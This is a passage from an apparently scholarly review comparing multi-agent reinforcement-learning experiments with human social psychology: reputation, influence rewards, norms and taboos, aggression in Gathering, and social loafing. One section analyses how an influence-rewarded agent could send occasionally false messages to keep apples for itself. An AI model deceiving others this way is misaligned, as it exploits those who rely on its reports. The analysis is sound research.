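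The formula also leaves out the distinctive feature of reputation, that others observe an agent and treat it accordingly. An agent's penalty depends on how much it has cleaned and how much cleaning it sees the others do. The penalty would be the same whether or not they could see the agent, and however they treated it afterwards.

### An experiment to separate fairness from reputation

Discriminant evidence, which separates a construct from similar ones, would require a version of Clean Up in which earnings, work and visibility vary independently. The table lists four changes to the game that keep selfish incentives as constant as possible, along with the behavior expected under each motive.

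| Change | Dislike of unequal earnings | Dislike of unequal work (the reputation formula) | Concern with others' opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give one player extra apples from outside the game | The lucky player cleans more | No change | Little change |
| Pool all apples and pay everyone equally | Players who have cleaned less don't catch up | They catch up | They catch up if others can see their record |
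| Let a player see the others' records, but hide the player's own from them | No change | No change | The player cleans less |
| Show a player's record to the others, but hide theirs from the player | No change | The player stops adjusting to the others | The player keeps cleaning |

In the identifiable condition of McKee and colleagues' experiment, the two changes most relevant to reputation happened together. Players could see the others' records, and the others could see theirs, so the results can't show which change affected the players' behaviour.

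The researcher would run all four changes with people and with two populations of agents, one with each formula. The agents would need to train in games where windfalls and hidden records occur at random, so that the test conditions are not new to them. The researcher should also include a population of selfish agents, because pooling the apples gives even selfish agents more reason to clean.

If people cleaned less when their own records were hidden, but the agents carried on as before, "reputation" would explain the human behaviour well but would be a misleading name for the agents' reward. If neither group changed its behaviour, both might be responding to unequal work, and "fairness" would be the better word.

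### Reputation that agents learn

Some newer models include a reputation score that other agents can observe, although the designers may still largely determine its effects. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed Q-learners on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Cooperation raised an agent's score and defection lowered it, by rules the designers fixed. Agents explored more when their score was lower than their neighbours' and less when it was higher. If the normal exploration rate is 10 per cent, an agent whose score is lower than its neighbours' by half the scale can explore 29 per cent of the time, and one whose score is higher by the same amount can explore 3 per cent of the time.

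This arrangement increased cooperation, especially when the rules gave low-scoring cooperators extra credit and penalised high-scoring defectors more. But when reputation has weight, an agent's score is part of what it tries to maximise, so it is rewarded directly for cooperating. Each agent chooses its move from a table that records only its own last action, so it can't favour neighbours with good reputations. The model therefore tests how a reputation bonus and selective exploration affect learning, and it contains no indirect reciprocity.

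Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, left more for the agents to learn. Ten agents in a social network meet in random pairs and play a donation game, in which one can pay 0.3 to give the other 0.5. Each agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. One network revises these scores in light of what the agent's neighbours report, and another revises a partner's score after a meeting, based on the last two encounters. Nothing in the design makes a high score good. Training adjusts both networks, along with the policy that uses the scores, to increase the agent's own earnings. (An extra term pulls each agent's scores towards its neighbours' average, so their agreement is partly designed in.)

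The agents learned to cooperate at a high rate, and they cooperated more often in networks with a few well-connected hubs than in networks where every agent was connected to every other. In a version where giving reduced the giver's payoff by only 0.1, ordinary PPO agents ended up defecting. When Song and colleagues stopped the agents from learning from neighbours' reports, cooperation fell considerably, and without the scores from direct experience it never developed.

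The agents learned an odd reputation rule, however. Where everyone was connected, they tended to defect against partners they had cooperated with and cooperate with those they had defected against. By contrast, the "leading eight", a well-known family of reputation rules from evolutionary theory, generally reward partners who have just cooperated. The learned pattern looks more like alternation, much as some Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated only after mutual defection. High overall cooperation is therefore weak evidence that agents treated partners with a good record better.

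Song and colleagues found behavior closer to a human concern with reputation when they put one learner among nine agents with fixed rules. Two of the nine cooperated unconditionally, and the other seven took a partner's reputation into account. The learner cooperated with the unconditional cooperators only slightly less than with the rest, even though they would not have retaliated if it had defected. Song and colleagues explain that fully exploiting them would have damaged the learner's reputation with the others. They could test this by retraining the learner in a group where the unconditional cooperators still play but can't pass on reports. If the learner then exploited them freely, this would show that its restraint had depended on those reports.

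## Influence, conformity and norms

An agent with a reputation to lose may hold back because of what others will do later. Agents also affect one another from moment to moment, and the members of a group may end up behaving alike. Suppose agent A turns north in an orchard, and agent B, which was heading south, turns north too. An observer could describe this in four ways:

- A influenced B. In the causal sense, this means only that B would have been less likely to turn if A had done something else. B may just have been getting out of A's way.
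- B copied A for information, because A's turn was a sign of apples in the north.
- B conformed to win approval or avoid disapproval.
- B followed a norm. The group has a rule about going north, and members penalise anyone who breaks it.

### Why people go along with a group

In the early 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Students who judged alone hardly ever made a mistake. Others sat among actors who, on certain trials, all gave the same wrong answer. These students went along with the actors on about a third of those trials, and roughly three quarters of the students did so at least once. Some said afterwards that they had thought the group must be right, while others said they had known it was wrong but had not wanted to stand out.

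In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named these two causes. Informational influence means accepting what others say or do as evidence about the world. Normative influence means conforming to others' expectations for the sake of their approval. Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's task with some participants face to face and others answering anonymously behind partitions. Anonymity removes most of the reason to seek approval but leaves the others' answers available as evidence. Anonymous participants conformed less, but they still conformed.

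Normative influence can occur without a social norm, as when someone laughs at a joke just to please a friend. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that enough members of a group know and prefer to follow if they believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others think they should follow it too and may punish them if they don't. If someone stops queueing on learning that nobody else queues or minds if they don't, queueing was a social norm for that person. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* contrasts such norms with moral norms, which many people regard as unconditional.

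### A reward for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built causal influence into agents. Agent k's reward is $\alpha e^k + \beta c^k$, where $e^k$ is its reward from the environment, $c^k$ is its influence on the others, and α and β are weights. Influence is

$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\left[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a^k} p(a^j \mid \tilde a^k, s^j)\,p(\tilde a^k \mid s^j)\right].$$

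The first part in the brackets gives the probabilities of agent j's possible actions, given what k did. The second part gives the same probabilities averaged over everything k might have done, weighted by how likely each action was. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the first part departs from the second, and is zero if they are the same. An agent therefore receives a larger reward when its action changes what the others are likely to do.

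For example, suppose A is equally likely to walk north or stand still. B goes north with probability 0.9 if A walks and 0.1 if A stands still, so the average is 0.5. When A walks, its influence on B is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37.$$

If B went north with probability 0.5 whatever A did, A's influence would be zero.

In their first experiment, Jaques and colleagues rewarded some agents in Clean Up and Harvest for influencing the others. To calculate the influence, they gave the program access to the other agents' policies. These groups eventually collected more apples than both groups of ordinary agents and groups whose members could observe one another's actions but received no reward for influence. In Harvest, groups without the influence reward hardly learned anything useful.

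Jaques and colleagues later removed the need for access to other agents' policies. Each agent trained a network to predict what the others would do next and used the predictions to estimate its own influence. Although these agents could not see one another's rewards, groups of them earned more than the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues. The comparisons use the best settings found for each type of agent, with five training runs each.

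In one high-scoring Clean Up group, an agent shown in purple stood still unless it was going after an apple, while the others wandered about waiting for apples to grow. Its movement therefore signalled that there were apples nearby. At one point it walked towards an apple that a yellow agent could not see, and the yellow agent became more likely to go that way. At another, it stood still in view of an agent cleaning the river, which signalled that no apples had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues compare these movements to the dance honeybees use to direct one another to food.

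The designers rewarded influence of any kind, so the purple agent's signal is a finding rather than something they specified. But it is a single case from a group that did well, and it doesn't show how often such signals develop. The yellow agent's response looks like informational influence. A researcher could check by making the purple agent move while the yellow agent has a clear view of the orchard. If the yellow agent uses the movement as evidence of apples, the movement should then have little effect on it.

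### Influence that helps and influence that harms

The influence formula does not include the other agent's reward. In the example above, A's influence is 0.37 whether its walk leads B to apples or away from them. It would also be 0.37 if A produced the same probabilities for B's actions by blocking its path or threatening it with the beam. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others in uncooperative ways.

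Jaques and colleagues argue that messages don't have this problem. In a second experiment, each agent sent a symbol to the others at every step. The part of the network that chose symbols was trained to gain influence, while the part that chose movements was trained only on apples. A listener can ignore a message, and will learn to if the message doesn't help it find apples, so influential messages should be useful. As evidence, they compared 100 training set-ups and found that agents that were more influenced by messages also earned more, with a correlation of .67 in Clean Up and .34 in Harvest.

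By this argument, the listener needs to benefit only on average, so the speaker can sometimes deceive it. Suppose a message meaning "apples in the north" is true seven times out of ten. If the listener gains 2 apples from following a true message and loses 1 from following a false one, it gains 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 apples on average. The listener will keep following the message, and the speaker can use the false messages to keep a patch for itself. Jaques and colleagues note that a speaker that lied would lose influence if agents met repeatedly, but might not if they met only once. Even in repeated meetings, a speaker would lose its influence only if it lied so often that following its messages no longer benefited the listener on average.

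The correlations also don't show that listening helps agents find apples, because some training set-ups may simply produce more capable agents, which both listen better and find more apples. A researcher could test this by replacing the messages to one trained listener with random symbols and measuring how much reward it loses. To look for manipulation, the researcher would then pick out the messages that changed the listener's action and compare the reward it earned with what it would have earned without them.

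This measure of influence also does not detect settled norms. If all members of a group pass each other on the left because other members once fined them for passing on the right, no one's move at a given step changes which side the others choose. The measured influence on that choice is therefore zero, even though the group's earlier fines led to it.

### Learning from experts

In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) designed a game in which agents have a strong reason to learn from others. An agent walks between three tiles that look identical. It gains 1 for the first tile it reaches and 1 for each later tile it visits in the correct order, but loses 1.5 for each wrong one. After the first tile there are two possible directions, so a guess is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25 on average. An agent can recover this loss by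 remembering the result and continuing round the tiles in the correct order. Until it learns to do that, it earns more by stopping after one tile, which is what agents trained alone did in every run.

Ndousse and colleagues then trained novices alongside experts that could find the order by trial and error and gained nothing by teaching. Ordinary PPO novices still stopped after one tile, partly because they learn only from their own rewards and earn none by watching an expert do something new.

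To overcome this, Ndousse and colleagues gave the novices the additional task of predicting the next image they would see. An unexpected move by an expert causes a prediction error, so a novice's network can learn from watching even when the novice earns no reward. In most runs, these novices eventually earned more than the experts. They waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties for its mistakes, then followed it to the tiles in the correct order.

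The novices' reliance on experts is a good example of informational influence. The experts neither rewarded nor penalised novices for following them, so the novices could not have been seeking approval. Agents did not learn to rely on experts when wrong tiles carried no penalty. People and other animals likewise rely more on social learning when finding out for themselves is difficult or dangerous. The trained novices also successfully followed new experts through a maze they had never seen.

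However, the novices could become dependent on the experts. Ndousse and colleagues tracked one novice that could at first solve the task alone. After about 500,000 episodes, it relied on experts and no longer explored without one. When the researchers switched it to a mixture of solo and shared episodes, it learned to handle both, and did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

A researcher could test whether a novice follows an expert for information or out of habit by displaying the correct order on the tiles in some training episodes. An agent that follows for information should stop when it can see the order. Some of Asch's participants went along with the group even though they could see the correct answer.

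Copying can also spread a behaviour through a population without any enforcement. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* discusses female fruit flies that watch other females mate with males of a certain colour and then prefer such males, which creates local traditions. Whether such a tradition counts as a norm depends on the definition. Under Bicchieri's, it is a norm only if the flies follow it partly because they think other flies expect them to.

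### A harmless berry made taboo

Many human rules, such as those about which clothes men may wear, have no obvious use. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) tested whether such "silly rules" could help a group learn to follow useful ones.

Their agents gathered berries worth 4 points each. Berries were plentiful, so the agents did not need to compete. One type was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry. This delay makes the poison hard to identify. If an agent eats a berry every five steps, it will eat about 20 others before the poison takes effect and cannot easily tell which berry was the cause.

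Agents could also fire a beam that cost the user 20 points and the target 35. Köster and colleagues compared three conditions:

| Condition | Taboo berries | Result of firing at an agent that has eaten one |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | Shooter loses 20, target loses 35 |
| Important rule | The poisonous berry | Shooter gains 15, target loses 35 |
| Silly rule | The poisonous berry and a harmless one | Shooter gains 15, target loses 35 |

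An agent that ate a taboo berry got a coloured mark that only other agents could see. The mark disappeared once one of them punished the agent. Each punishment lowered the group's total score by 20 points, so a taboo could benefit the group only if it prevented enough poisoning.

Without rules, agents never learned to avoid the poison. With the important rule they did, because the penalty came much sooner than the poison's effects. With the additional silly rule they learned faster, and they eventually ate fewer taboo berries in total even though there were twice as many to avoid. Groups with the silly rule also earned more for a while, most clearly in the fourth and fifth of the ten periods into which Köster and colleagues divided training.

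They attribute the result to a difference between enforcing a rule and complying with it. An agent enforces every taboo the same way, by spotting a marked player, chasing it and hitting it. But to comply, it must learn separately for each berry whether to leave it alone. A second taboo leads to more violations early in training, which gives agents more practice at punishing. Once punishment is quick and reliable, agents can more easily connect it with the berry they have just eaten.

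The order in which the behaviours developed supports this explanation. Agents first stopped shooting unmarked players, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only then ate fewer taboo berries. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more early on were poisoned less later (a correlation of −.79). With two taboos the correlation was −.39, which could be due to chance. But populations that happen to learn quickly may be better at both punishing and avoiding poison, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of practice. A more direct test would keep the single taboo and add scripted players that become marked at random. If agents then learned to avoid the poison as quickly as they did with the silly rule, practice at punishing would be enough to explain the rule's benefit.

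Köster and colleagues built much of the apparent norm into this experiment. They chose the taboo berries, made violators change colour and gave agents 15 points for punishing them, almost the value of four berries. They say these points can represent either an inner motive or an outside reward. Either way, the agents learned to earn points by punishing violators and to avoid being punished, rather than developing a wish to punish them. In a 2021 draft of the paper, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster and colleagues call it a clear limitation that they had not shown how the norms emerge.

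Every violator carried the same mark, so the berry-eating agents could transfer enforcement from one rule to another unusually easily. People have to recognise a queue-jumper and a plagiarist by different signs. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* describes research into whether people who watch others punish some violations can work out general rules of enforcement and apply them to new violations.

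### Learning what the group punishes

The agents of Vinitsky and colleagues had to learn which behaviour to punish. Each trained a classifier, a network that estimates from the current view whether the group would fire at the agent in sight. The training data came from everyone's shots and everyone's missed opportunities to shoot. If Ψ is the estimate, an agent receives the intrinsic reward

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it fires and } \Psi \geq 0.5,\\ -\beta & \text{if it fires and } \Psi < 0.5,\\ 0 & \text{if it does not fire.}\end{cases}$$

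In the main experiments β was twice α, so firing against the group's pattern cost more than firing in line with it earned.

This reward can turn an accidental pattern into a rule. Suppose that early in training, agents have 1,000 opportunities to fire at grey agents and 1,000 at red ones, and they happen to hit 60 grey and 40 red. Grey agents account for 60 per cent of the hits but only 49.5 per cent of the missed opportunities. Vinitsky and colleagues gave hits and missed opportunities equal total weight in training, so an accurate classifier would give grey an estimate of 0.60/(0.60 + 0.495) = 0.55 and red, by the same calculation, 0.44. Agents now earn α for firing at grey and lose β for firing at red, so they fire at grey more often, which moves the classifier's estimates for the two colours further apart.

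Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. They studied it in Allelopathic Harvest, where 16 agents can replant berries in red, green or blue, and each colour grows faster the more common it is. Everyone gains if the group settles on one colour, but half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green. Agents take on the colour they last planted, and turn grey at random after eating. In 20 training runs, groups of agents with the classifier moved further towards a single colour and earned more than groups of ordinary agents. Agents with the classifier fired about as often as ordinary agents, so the gain came from a change in whom they fired at.

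Some groups settled on blue, which none of their members preferred. This resembles human norms that persist even though hardly anyone likes them. This result is better evidence of an emergent norm than the berry taboos, because the designers did not choose which colour the group would enforce. They did, however, give the agents a motive to enforce whatever the group enforced.

Agents in this game can also gain by driving off rivals, so the earliest shots may not have expressed disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that their classifiers may first have learned something as simple as firing at a competitor for a visible berry. If so, a rule that looks like disapproval of free-riders could have begun as rivalry over food.

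To keep the norm in place, Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When the classifiers kept learning in a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that once nobody breaks a rule, the classifiers get no more examples of punishment for breaking it and may forget the rule. Another is that agents were still accidentally punishing cooperators, and the classifiers learned from those punishments too.

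### Avoiding the berry when nobody can punish

Köster and colleagues also tested their trained agents one at a time in a room containing only one berry. The agents had up to 30 steps to eat it and did not learn during the test. Those from populations with a taboo on the poisonous berry avoided it, and those from the silly-rule populations avoided the harmless taboo berry as well, although no other agent was there to punish them.

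If a person kept to a food taboo when alone, people might say they had internalised the norm. The harmless berry is the better test of whether this description fits the agents, because eating it would have earned 4 points and its only disadvantage had been punishment. The simplest explanation for avoiding it is a habit left over from past penalties, which the agent could not lose because it was no longer learning. Similarly, a dog once shocked by a fence may avoid it for years after the power is cut, and nobody would say the dog was following a norm.

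Caution could also explain the result. In training, an agent that ate a taboo berry out of sight stayed marked until someone punished it, so eating one in an empty room could still lead to punishment later. To rule out this explanation, a researcher could sometimes shut agents in a room during training and remove any marks before letting them out, so they could learn that eating there has no consequences.

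*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests estimating how far someone follows a norm for its own sake by checking how much their compliance depends on reward. This would give the wrong answer for the agents, because a habit doesn't depend on current rewards either. An agent that blindly avoided a colour would appear deeply committed to the rule.

Bicchieri's definition gives a better test because it makes compliance depend on what others do and expect. The table shows what an agent should do under each of three explanations.

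| Change | Habit | Avoiding penalties | Following a social norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is alone and has learned that eating in private is safe | Avoids the berry | Eats it | May still avoid it |
| The agent watches others eat the berry, and nobody objects | Avoids it | Eats it | Eats it |
| Others avoid the berry and object when someone eats it, but can no longer impose a penalty | Avoids it | Eats it | Avoids it |

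The second row separates habit from norm-following. If an agent starts eating the berry after watching others eat it freely, its avoidance depended on the others rather than being a fixed response to a colour. The third row is needed to separate norm-following from avoiding penalties. *Punish and Voice* describes an experiment in which people played a public goods game under three conditions: with punishment, with messages, and with both. Agents would need a way to object, like these messages, without reducing the target's reward.

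The test would be unfair to agents trained like those of Köster and colleagues. Their taboos never changed, so they could learn nothing new about which berries were safe by watching others, and they would probably avoid the berry in all three rows. The researcher should change the taboo from one episode to the next and give agents enough memory to learn the current one by watching. The agents of Vinitsky and colleagues are somewhat closer to having expectations about what others approve of, since each has a classifier that explicitly predicts what the group will punish. But after the classifier stops learning, an agent that joins a group with the opposite rule will keep predicting its old group's disapproval.

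Agents that learn only from berries and penalties have no evident reason to pass the test in the third row. A designer could add a reward for doing what others approve of, but that would build in norm-following. Norm-following might also develop without such a reward if, for example, agents that ignored objections later lost partners. The researcher would then have to remove this consequence too before concluding that the agents were following a norm.

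People might not always pass either. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much human enforcement is very simple, because familiar behaviour makes people feel good and therefore friendly, and unfamiliar behaviour does the opposite. Someone who frowns at a stranger's odd table manners may have no belief about what the group expects. Researchers should therefore try the same three changes on people, using an unfamiliar rule taught in the laboratory, before treating human behaviour as the standard for agents.

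## Aggression and social loafing

An agent that fires at others looks aggressive, and one that stands still while its teammates work looks lazy. When we use these words about people, we imply that they want to hurt someone or avoid effort. Most of the agents that researchers and journalists have described this way got no reward for hurting anyone and had no effort to avoid, so their behaviour needs another explanation.

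### Intent to harm

*Human Aggression* (Anderson and Bushman, 2002) defines aggression as behaviour directed at another individual with the immediate intent to cause harm. The aggressor must also believe that the behaviour will harm the target and that the target wants to avoid it. This excludes accidents and the pain a dentist causes, since the dentist doesn't think the patient wants to avoid the treatment. Everyday usage is looser. For example, Noba's introductory text *Aggression and Violence* notes that people may call a pushy salesperson aggressive, even though the salesperson doesn't want to harm customers.

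Psychologists have traditionally distinguished hostile aggression, an angry and impulsive reaction meant to hurt, from instrumental aggression, a planned means to some other end. Anderson and Bushman keep the distinction but apply it only to the aggressor's ultimate goal. A robber and someone who beats up an enemy both intend harm when they act, but the robber ultimately wants money, while the other wants the victim to suffer. By this definition, even instrumental aggression requires an intent to harm, so an agent isn't aggressive merely because it gains from something that leaves another agent worse off.

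### The beam and the apples

Leibo and colleagues measured "aggressiveness" in Gathering, a game in which two players collect apples worth 1 point each. Each apple grows back after a fixed delay. A player can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove a rival from the game for a set number of steps, but hits don't directly change either player's score.

Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps in many versions of the game, varying how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit player stayed out of the game. Agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarcer or removals were longer.

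An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose an orchard produces one apple every five steps and two agents share the apples equally, so each eats 0.1 apples per step. One agent spends six steps turning, aiming and hitting the other twice, and so misses 0.6 apples. The rival then disappears for 25 steps, during which the attacker eats 0.2 apples per step instead of 0.1. It gains 2.5 apples, or 1.9 after subtracting the 0.6 it missed. If the rival came back after only five steps, the attacker would gain 0.5 apples, less than it missed. The attacker would also end up with fewer apples if they grew faster than one agent could eat them. If it can eat an apple every two steps with or without a rival nearby, it misses three apples during the six-step attack and gains nothing afterwards.

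Because an attack's gain comes after its loss, its value also depends on the discount factor. The attack in the example is worth about 1.5 apples at a discount factor of 0.99 and almost nothing at 0.9. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with higher discount factors fired more readily, except where apples were very plentiful.

The beam's effect on access to apples is therefore enough to explain why agents use it. Hostility is a poor explanation, because agents learned to fire less when apples were plentiful, even though the beam removes a rival just as effectively then. Instrumental aggression is harder to rule out, because the agent's network may well have learned that two hits make the rival disappear, which is what frees the apples. But the agent's reward doesn't depend on whether the rival loses anything by disappearing.

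A researcher could test whether agents fire to harm a rival or to get the apples to themselves by changing where a hit player goes. A hit would send the rival to a second orchard with more apples in half of the episodes and to an empty room in the other half, and a colour on the map would show which. The shooter would gain the same either way. If trained agents fired equally often in both kinds of episode, they would be removing the rival without regard to harm. The agents that Hughes and colleagues penalised for earning less than others would probably fire more when the rival faced the empty room, because a richer neighbour's losses raise their reward. Their behaviour is closer to aggression in the psychologists' sense than that of the agents in Gathering.

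### How policies became cooperative or defecting

To test whether Gathering is a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues took cooperative policies from versions of the game with plentiful apples and brief removals, and defecting policies from versions with scarce apples and long removals. When they matched these policies against each other, most of the versions that were social dilemmas turned out to be prisoner's dilemmas. An agent facing a defector does better to defect too, because two defectors take turns removing each other and each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas an agent that never fires gets no time alone with them.

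The measure of aggressiveness was the number of times an agent fired, divided by the time both players were in the game. Some of these shots were random. The agents had eight actions and chose among them at random at the start of training, so they fired on one step in eight, or about 125 times in a 1,000-step episode. By the end, they still chose at random on 10 per cent of steps, which alone produced 12 or 13 shots per episode. The frequent shooting in the earliest episodes therefore came from agents that had not yet learned anything about the beam.

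Random action can't easily explain the effect of scarcity, because agents explored on the same schedule whether apples were scarce or plentiful. Leibo and colleagues also report that when an agent's rate of firing changed during training, it almost always rose. Random firing became rarer during that time, so the rise must come from learning. The comparison between long and short removals is slightly less secure. The rate is calculated over only the steps when both agents are present, so if the count includes shots fired while the rival was away, long removals raise the measured rate even when behaviour stays the same. An agent that fired at random on 1.25 per cent of steps would have a measured rate of 2.5 per cent if its rival was absent half the time.

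### Larger networks in Gathering and Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, the other game in the study, two agents play wolves that chase a third player, the prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Leibo and colleagues measured cooperation by the average number of wolves present at a capture. By this measure, catching the prey together counts as cooperation, although it looks at least as aggressive as firing a beam. Some pairs learned to find each other before hunting. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

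Leibo and colleagues trained agents with smaller and larger neural networks in both games. Larger networks made agents less cooperative in Gathering, where they fired more often, but more cooperative in Wolfpack, where they hunted alone less often.

They explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn. An agent in Gathering can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but has to track the rival to hit it. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is the simpler policy because hunting together requires coordination. Larger networks are better at learning whichever behaviour is more complex. One could test this explanation by giving Gathering agents a beam that aims itself. If difficulty is the reason, small networks should fire about as often as large ones.

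This explanation also makes "aggressiveness" less suitable as the name of a trait. An agent with a small network may rarely fire because it can't hit anything, in which case a low score would reflect poor aim rather than peacefulness.

### "Highly aggressive" in the news

The phrase "highly aggressive" comes from the paper, where it describes policies that agents learned when apples were scarce or removals were long. Several news reports in February 2017 also attributed a state of mind to the AI. Burgess (2017) wrote in *Google Deep Mind AI adapts to the environment it is in*, for WIRED UK, that the AI could act aggressively "when it feels it is going to lose out". A *Daily Express* report by Martin (2017), *Google’s DeepMind becomes ‘highly aggressive’ when stressed warns search giant*, mentioned "stressful situations" and "fear of losing". ScienceAlert's report, which Proto Thema reprinted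 as *Googles new AI has learned to become highly aggressive in stressful situations* (2017), similarly described DeepMind as feeling that it was about to lose.

Gathering has no winners or losers, because each agent's reward is the number of apples it eats. Leibo and colleagues use "fear" as a technical term for P − S, the difference between what an agent earns by defecting against a defector and what it earns by cooperating with one.

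Agents learned different policies in different versions of the game, over millions of steps. The reports also wrongly suggest that one agent turned aggressive when its situation got worse. The summary that Leibo and colleagues wrote for DeepMind's website may have encouraged this misreading, because it describes the agents learning to tag each other "as the number of apples is reduced".

Martin also described DeepMind, a company, as if it were a single AI program that had beaten the world champion at Go and now "continued on its ruthless streak". The agents in Gathering learned from scratch, and by default their networks had two hidden layers of 32 units each. If every unit is connected to the whole layer before it, each network has about 34,000 adjustable numbers.

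ScienceAlert, quoted in OODA Loop (2017), *Google’s new AI has learned to become “highly aggressive” in stressful situations*, wrote that "sabotage, greed, and aggression set in" with more complex forms of DeepMind. Apart from the wording, that describes Gathering fairly well, but Wolfpack showed the opposite effect.

Other coverage was more careful, at least in the text. SiliconANGLE's *DeepMind’s AIs can fight or cooperate* (2017) compared the agents to people in its headline but explained that the agents got no direct reward for using the beam. Fortune's *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate* (Morris, 2017) described research on how learning machines work together and sometimes fail to. A Bloomberg article by Jeremy Kahn ran under headlines such as TechCentral's *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us* (2017) and *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill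 or Cooperate*. But it reported Leibo's explanation that the agents had no short-term memory and so could not infer each other's intentions.

The results from Gathering are informative even if the agents felt nothing. Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, a commentary for O'Reilly, took the other extreme position, arguing that we learn "nothing at all" from the experiment and that people who don't want agents to shoot shouldn't give them guns. But every agent had the beam, and how much they used it depended on the supply of apples and the size of their networks.

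### Shouting in groups

Social loafing is the tendency of people to put in less effort when they work with others. The idea goes back to Max Ringelmann, a French professor of agricultural engineering, who measured how hard people pulled on a rope. They averaged 63 kg alone, but groups of eight pulled only 248 kg, about half the total for eight people pulling separately.

A group may achieve less than its members could separately because they get in each other's way or because they try less hard. Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, separated these two causes by asking students to shout as loudly as they could. The students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of shouting, so they could not tell who else was making a noise. On some trials, a student shouted alone but believed that others were shouting too. Any loss of loudness on these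 trials had to come from reduced effort.

| Group size | Output per person in real groups | Output when others only seemed to be shouting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 82% |
| 6 | 36% | 74% |

Compared with what people produced alone, pairs lost 18 percentage points to reduced effort and 16 to poor coordination. Groups of six lost 26 points to reduced effort and 38 to poor coordination.

Latane and colleagues suggest three reasons for the reduced effort. People may expect others to slack and see no point in working harder than the others. They may aim for a noise that is loud enough rather than as loud as possible, although the experimenters' constant reminders make this unlikely. Or they may feel that their effort makes little difference to what they get, because nobody can tell who produced how much. If a group of n people divides the credit equally, each person gets back 1/n of the credit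 their effort adds. Suppose a louder shout adds 1 unit of credit and takes effort equivalent to 0.3 units. Shouting louder is worthwhile alone and in a pair, where the shouter gets back 0.5, but not in a group of six, where the shouter gets back 0.17.

Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined 78 studies in 1993 and found a moderate social loafing effect across many tasks and kinds of people, according to Simply Psychology's *Social Loafing in Psychology*. Their explanation, the collective effort model, is that people put in less effort if they expect nobody to recognise or reward it. FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)* adds that people may also disengage because their contribution seems unnecessary.

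### Agents that stop contributing

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes something that looks similar in teams of agents that receive one shared reward. One agent learns to do the task while another learns to do very little, which the paper calls the lazy-agent problem.

Social loafing can arise in a football team of two learning agents whose shared reward is the number of goals. If the better player scores with 40 per cent of its shots and the weaker one with 10 per cent, the team loses an average of 0.3 goals whenever the weaker player takes a shot that its teammate could have taken. The weaker player therefore learns to leave the shooting to its teammate. This is the right choice for the team given the weaker player's present skill, but that player stops practising and never becomes a second good scorer, which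 would help the team more.

This agent has little in common with a student who shouts less in a group, because shooting takes it no more effort than standing still. It also gets the whole team reward, so it gains from leaving work to others only if the team gains too. The free-riders in Clean Up fit the third explanation of Latane and colleagues better, since an agent that cleans gives up time in the orchard and gets only part of the benefit.

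Agents with a shared reward also have trouble telling who earned it. An agent may be standing still when its teammate scores out of sight, and its next update will then make standing still more likely. Sunehag and colleagues addressed this with value decomposition. Each agent's network estimates a value from that agent's own observations and actions, and the program adds the estimates together:

$$Q_{\text{team}} \approx \tilde Q_1 + \tilde Q_2.$$

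Training adjusts both networks until the sum of their estimates predicts the team's reward. Since each estimate depends only on what one agent sees and does, the reward for a delivery tends to be included in the estimate of the agent that made it. In the game Fetch, where agents carry items back to a base, an agent's estimate rose shortly before its own deliveries, although the environment provided no information about which agent had earned the points.

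Across seven tasks, agents with value decomposition did much better than agents that learned separately from the team reward, and better than a single network that controlled both players. But value decomposition did not always prevent laziness. In a version of Fetch with only one corridor, where a clumsy agent can easily block its teammate, one agent still became lazy unless the two shared their network weights. Sharing weights gives both agents the same policy, so one can't easily learn to work while the other learns to idle, and what one learns improves the other.

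### The same remedy for different causes

Identifying individual contributions should reduce both loafing in people and laziness in learning agents. Latane and colleagues expected people to work equally hard in groups of any size if their own output were identifiable and determined their rewards. Designers of learning agents have long used difference rewards, which credit an agent with the team's result minus the result the team would have had without it.

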